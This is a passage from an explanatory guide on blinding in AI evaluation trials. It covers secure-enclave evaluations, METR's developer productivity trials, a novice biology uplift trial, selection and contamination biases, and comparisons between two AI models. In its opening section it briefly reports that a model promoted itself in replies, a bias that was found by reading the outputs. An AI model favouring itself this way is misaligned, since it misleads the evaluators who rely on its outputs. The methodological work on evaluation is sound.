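*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes running the test in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The developer and the evaluator first check a cryptographic signature that shows which software the enclave is running. The developer then sends in the model's weights, the evaluator sends in the prompts, and the code runs only if both have approved it. The evaluator receives summary scores, and the enclave shuts down. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite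 on private safety questions, including a set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute about harmful content in the local context.

Secret prompts would help in a test of a safety intervention, because the developer couldn't train the treated model to pass them. They wouldn't stop a grader from favouring the treated model or an analyst from choosing a convenient measure. A developer could add blinding in the clinical sense by sending a treated model and a baseline into the enclave under random codes. But an evaluator who receives only summary scores can't read the replies. Gringras found the scoring bug by reading replies, and Gupta and colleagues learned the same way that the ordinary model promoted itself too.

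## What if people in an AI trial must know whether they have the AI?

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI and compare how well they do. The researchers can hardly hide from participants whether they have the AI, though they can hide from a grader which model wrote a reply. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and write that the results increasingly inform decisions about AI.

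These studies matter for safety because a model that answers exam questions about viruses may still not help a novice much in a laboratory. If it does make novices much more likely to succeed, its developer may need stronger safeguards before release. Results so far vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial of 15 teams that found no significant benefit for planning a biological attack, and a 2026 computer-based study in which AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate.

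A placebo is rarely possible. People would soon recognise a chatbot that gave useless answers, and the time they wasted on it would make them do worse than people with no chatbot. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, the control arm often has basic internet access but no AI.

People who know they don't have the AI can react in opposite ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some may lose heart and try less, which makes the AI look more useful than it is. Others may work harder to prove they can manage without it, which makes it look less useful. People with the AI may also try harder, because the tool is new or because they think the researchers expect them to do well.

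### The METR developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

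When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, each taking about two hours. Every developer worked under both conditions, so a few unusually fast people could not all end up in one arm.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

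log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time. The forecast adjusts for difficulty, which mattered because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and their average time was 34% longer before the adjustment. The table compares the adjusted result with what people expected and believed. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

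| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% (2% to 39%) | 119 |

The developers still believed that AI had saved them a fifth of their time when it had added almost that much. A trial that relied on a final survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

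The measured result also rests on self-reports, because the developers recorded their own time on each task. Becker and colleagues checked these times against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' own times and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers therefore recorded their time about as reliably with AI as without it, yet they misjudged how AI had affected their speed overall. Hoping that AI helps can bias a general impression after months of work more than a record of minutes for one task.

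The gap doesn't show how much of the misjudgment came from knowing the arm. Some developers said that working with AI felt like less effort, and people can mistake easier work for faster work. Nobody in the trial used AI without knowing it, so the effect of easier work can't be separated from the effect of knowing the arm.

#### Did knowing the arm cause the slowdown?

Good timekeeping prevents detection bias but not performance bias. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the developers' awareness of the study may have changed how they worked. Several developers said taking part sometimes led them to use AI too much, although the slowdown was not clearly different among those who reported using it normally. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so they could have saved tasks without AI for when they had more energy. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, which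 could be chance (P = 0.16) but might mean they took on more within each task.

The developers expected AI to make them faster, but it slowed them down, so their hopes are unlikely to have biased the result directly. Becker and colleagues think those hopes contributed to the slowdown indirectly, because they led developers to keep using the tools. Developers would do the same in ordinary work. Whether this effect counts as bias depends on whether the question is about the tool itself or about giving people access to it, as with a patient's response to an openly offered treatment.

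### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR reports the results but considers them unreliable (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Trial | Change in time with AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | Early 2025 | +19% (2% to 39%) |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% (−38% to 9%) |
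| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% (−15% to 9%) |

The negative figures suggest that AI was now saving time, although both intervals include zero. METR believes the real saving was probably larger, because the prospect of working without AI changed who took part and what they worked on. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

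One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose she has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours with or without AI, and the other two take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. If she submits only the eight, the trial will show no benefit. But all ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. METR thinks the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but in this example two missing tasks account for the whole saving.

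Because this selection happens before the coin flip, the trial still gives the right answer for the tasks that developers submit, but its answer is wrong for their work as a whole. Dropping a task after the coin flip is worse, because it makes the arms different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier, and AI would look slower by comparison.

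The evidence for this selection comes mainly from surveys and conversations, so nobody knows how much it changed the estimates. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made their times hard to record.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but they would be less like the developers' real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more people might refuse to join if they could be assigned to work without AI for the whole trial.

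### A laboratory trial of novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

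The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people (5.2%) with LLMs succeeded, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) with the internet alone. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively.

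The trial showed some signs of a benefit. On the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). In an analysis of all five tasks combined, which the team added later, LLMs appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

#### Who knew the arm

The participants knew their arm, as did two coordinators who collected the samples but did not help design the study, score the outcomes or analyse the data. The investigators, statistician, data analysts and other staff did not know who was in which arm. Each participant submitted samples under a secret code, and staff mixed samples from both arms before testing so that the time of arrival would not reveal the arm.

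Most of the scoring relied on instruments and left little room for judgment. For example, a machine counted the living cells, and an outside company sequenced the DNA. But the team still had to decide what counted as success. After the trial ended, it lowered the amount of virus required, because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original target. The team made this change before anyone revealed who was in each arm. If the investigators had known, they could have chosen a threshold that favoured one arm.

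Instruments can't correct for differences in effort, but the controls showed little sign of giving up. In the internet (control) arm, 12 of the 76 people left early or missed too many sessions, compared with 13 of the 77 in the LLM arm. The two arms also reported similar effort and frustration. These checks might not reveal whether some controls worked harder because they had no AI.

Between weeks 2 and 8, people without LLMs became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while people with LLMs came to find them less helpful. If the outcome had been participants' ratings of how useful AI is, the result would have depended on which arm the researchers asked.

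### Blinding everyone else

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting whether participants, the researchers who run the trial, outcome assessors and analysts knew the assigned arms. If blinding is impossible because the AI's presence is obvious, researchers should report that. When people grade the work, researchers should remove identifying data, shuffle the order and use blinded graders who have no other role in the study. Graders should use the same criteria for both arms.

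The recommendations also set a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70. But as in the medical trials with two assessors, close agreement doesn't rule out bias, and graders may still recognise AI writing by its style. The framework is new, and its developers caution that nobody has tested whether following it improves studies.

Blinded grading does not prevent participants in one arm from trying harder than those in the other, and blinded assessment has the same limitation in an open-label drug trial. To detect differences in effort, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests logging active and idle time, the number of questions people ask the AI, and how often they revise their work. These records can show that effort differed but not why, since people may do less because the AI does more.

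### Controls who use AI anyway

A control participant in an AI trial can often get the treatment at home, unlike a patient in a drug trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people may use commercial AI tools after hours, especially if they can earn a bonus for doing well. They may also use AI without meaning to, because search engines now include it.

METR found AI use in three of 54 screen recordings of tasks that were supposed to be done without it. It also allowed ordinary search engines, some of which use AI. Hong and colleagues blocked known LLM tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on the computers and the network. In a final survey, four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI occasionally for the study, and others may have used it without saying so. Excluding the four didn't change the conclusions.

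*Principles and Guidelines* recommends monitoring AI use and first comparing everyone according to their assigned arm, whatever they actually used. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of using the AI:

effect of use = difference between arms / difference in the share who used AI

Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. If everyone in the AI arm uses it but a quarter of the controls do too, the controls' success rate will be 25%, and the difference between the arms will be only 15 points. Dividing by 0.75, the difference in AI use between the arms, gives the true effect of 20 points.

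This correction assumes that the assigned arm affects success only through the use of AI. If being assigned to the control arm also discourages people, the correction enlarges the resulting bias. Suppose 3 of the 15 points come from controls who gave up. The true effect of use is then 12 / 0.75 = 16 points, but the formula still gives 20. Excluding the controls who used AI can also bias the estimate, because they may have been the most determined participants or the ones who were struggling most.

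### Recording expectations

METR could show how wrong the developers were because it had asked for their forecasts before assigning the tasks. *Principles and Guidelines* likewise recommends recording people's attitudes to AI, their experience with it and their skill at the task before they learn which arm they are in. Answers given later may reflect disappointment with the assignment.

Researchers can then check whether the AI seems to help most among people who expected the most from it. That pattern would suggest bias but not prove it, because enthusiasts may have had more practice and may actually use the AI better. Forecasts also can't reveal much about people who were so enthusiastic that they refused to take part.

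### Comparing two AIs

Researchers can give everyone an AI and hide which one each person has. For example, two groups could use the same chat window, with one group's connected to a new model and the other's to an older one. Neither group then has reason to feel left out. The psychiatrists who played patients in Schmidgall's study, described earlier, were blinded in much the same way. *Principles and Guidelines* lists an alternative tool as one possible control, and recommends making the interfaces identical apart from the AI assistance.

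Participants may still recognise a newer model because it replies faster or makes fewer mistakes. They may recognise a model with safety filters because it refuses requests. As in drug trials, asking participants early on to guess which model they have can help show whether this has happened.

Comparing two versions of an AI model shows how much more the new one helps than the old one, but not how much it helps compared with having no AI. Adding a third, open arm without AI would let researchers estimate that too, though less reliably. Suppose 50% of people finish a task with the new model, 40% with the old one and 30% without AI. If the blinding works, the 10-point gap between the models reflects a real difference in how much they help. The 10-point gap between the old model and no AI also includes any effect of knowing that one has an AI. The design resembles the three-arm acupuncture trials,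 but the old model is not a placebo, so researchers can't treat the gap between it and no AI as pure bias.
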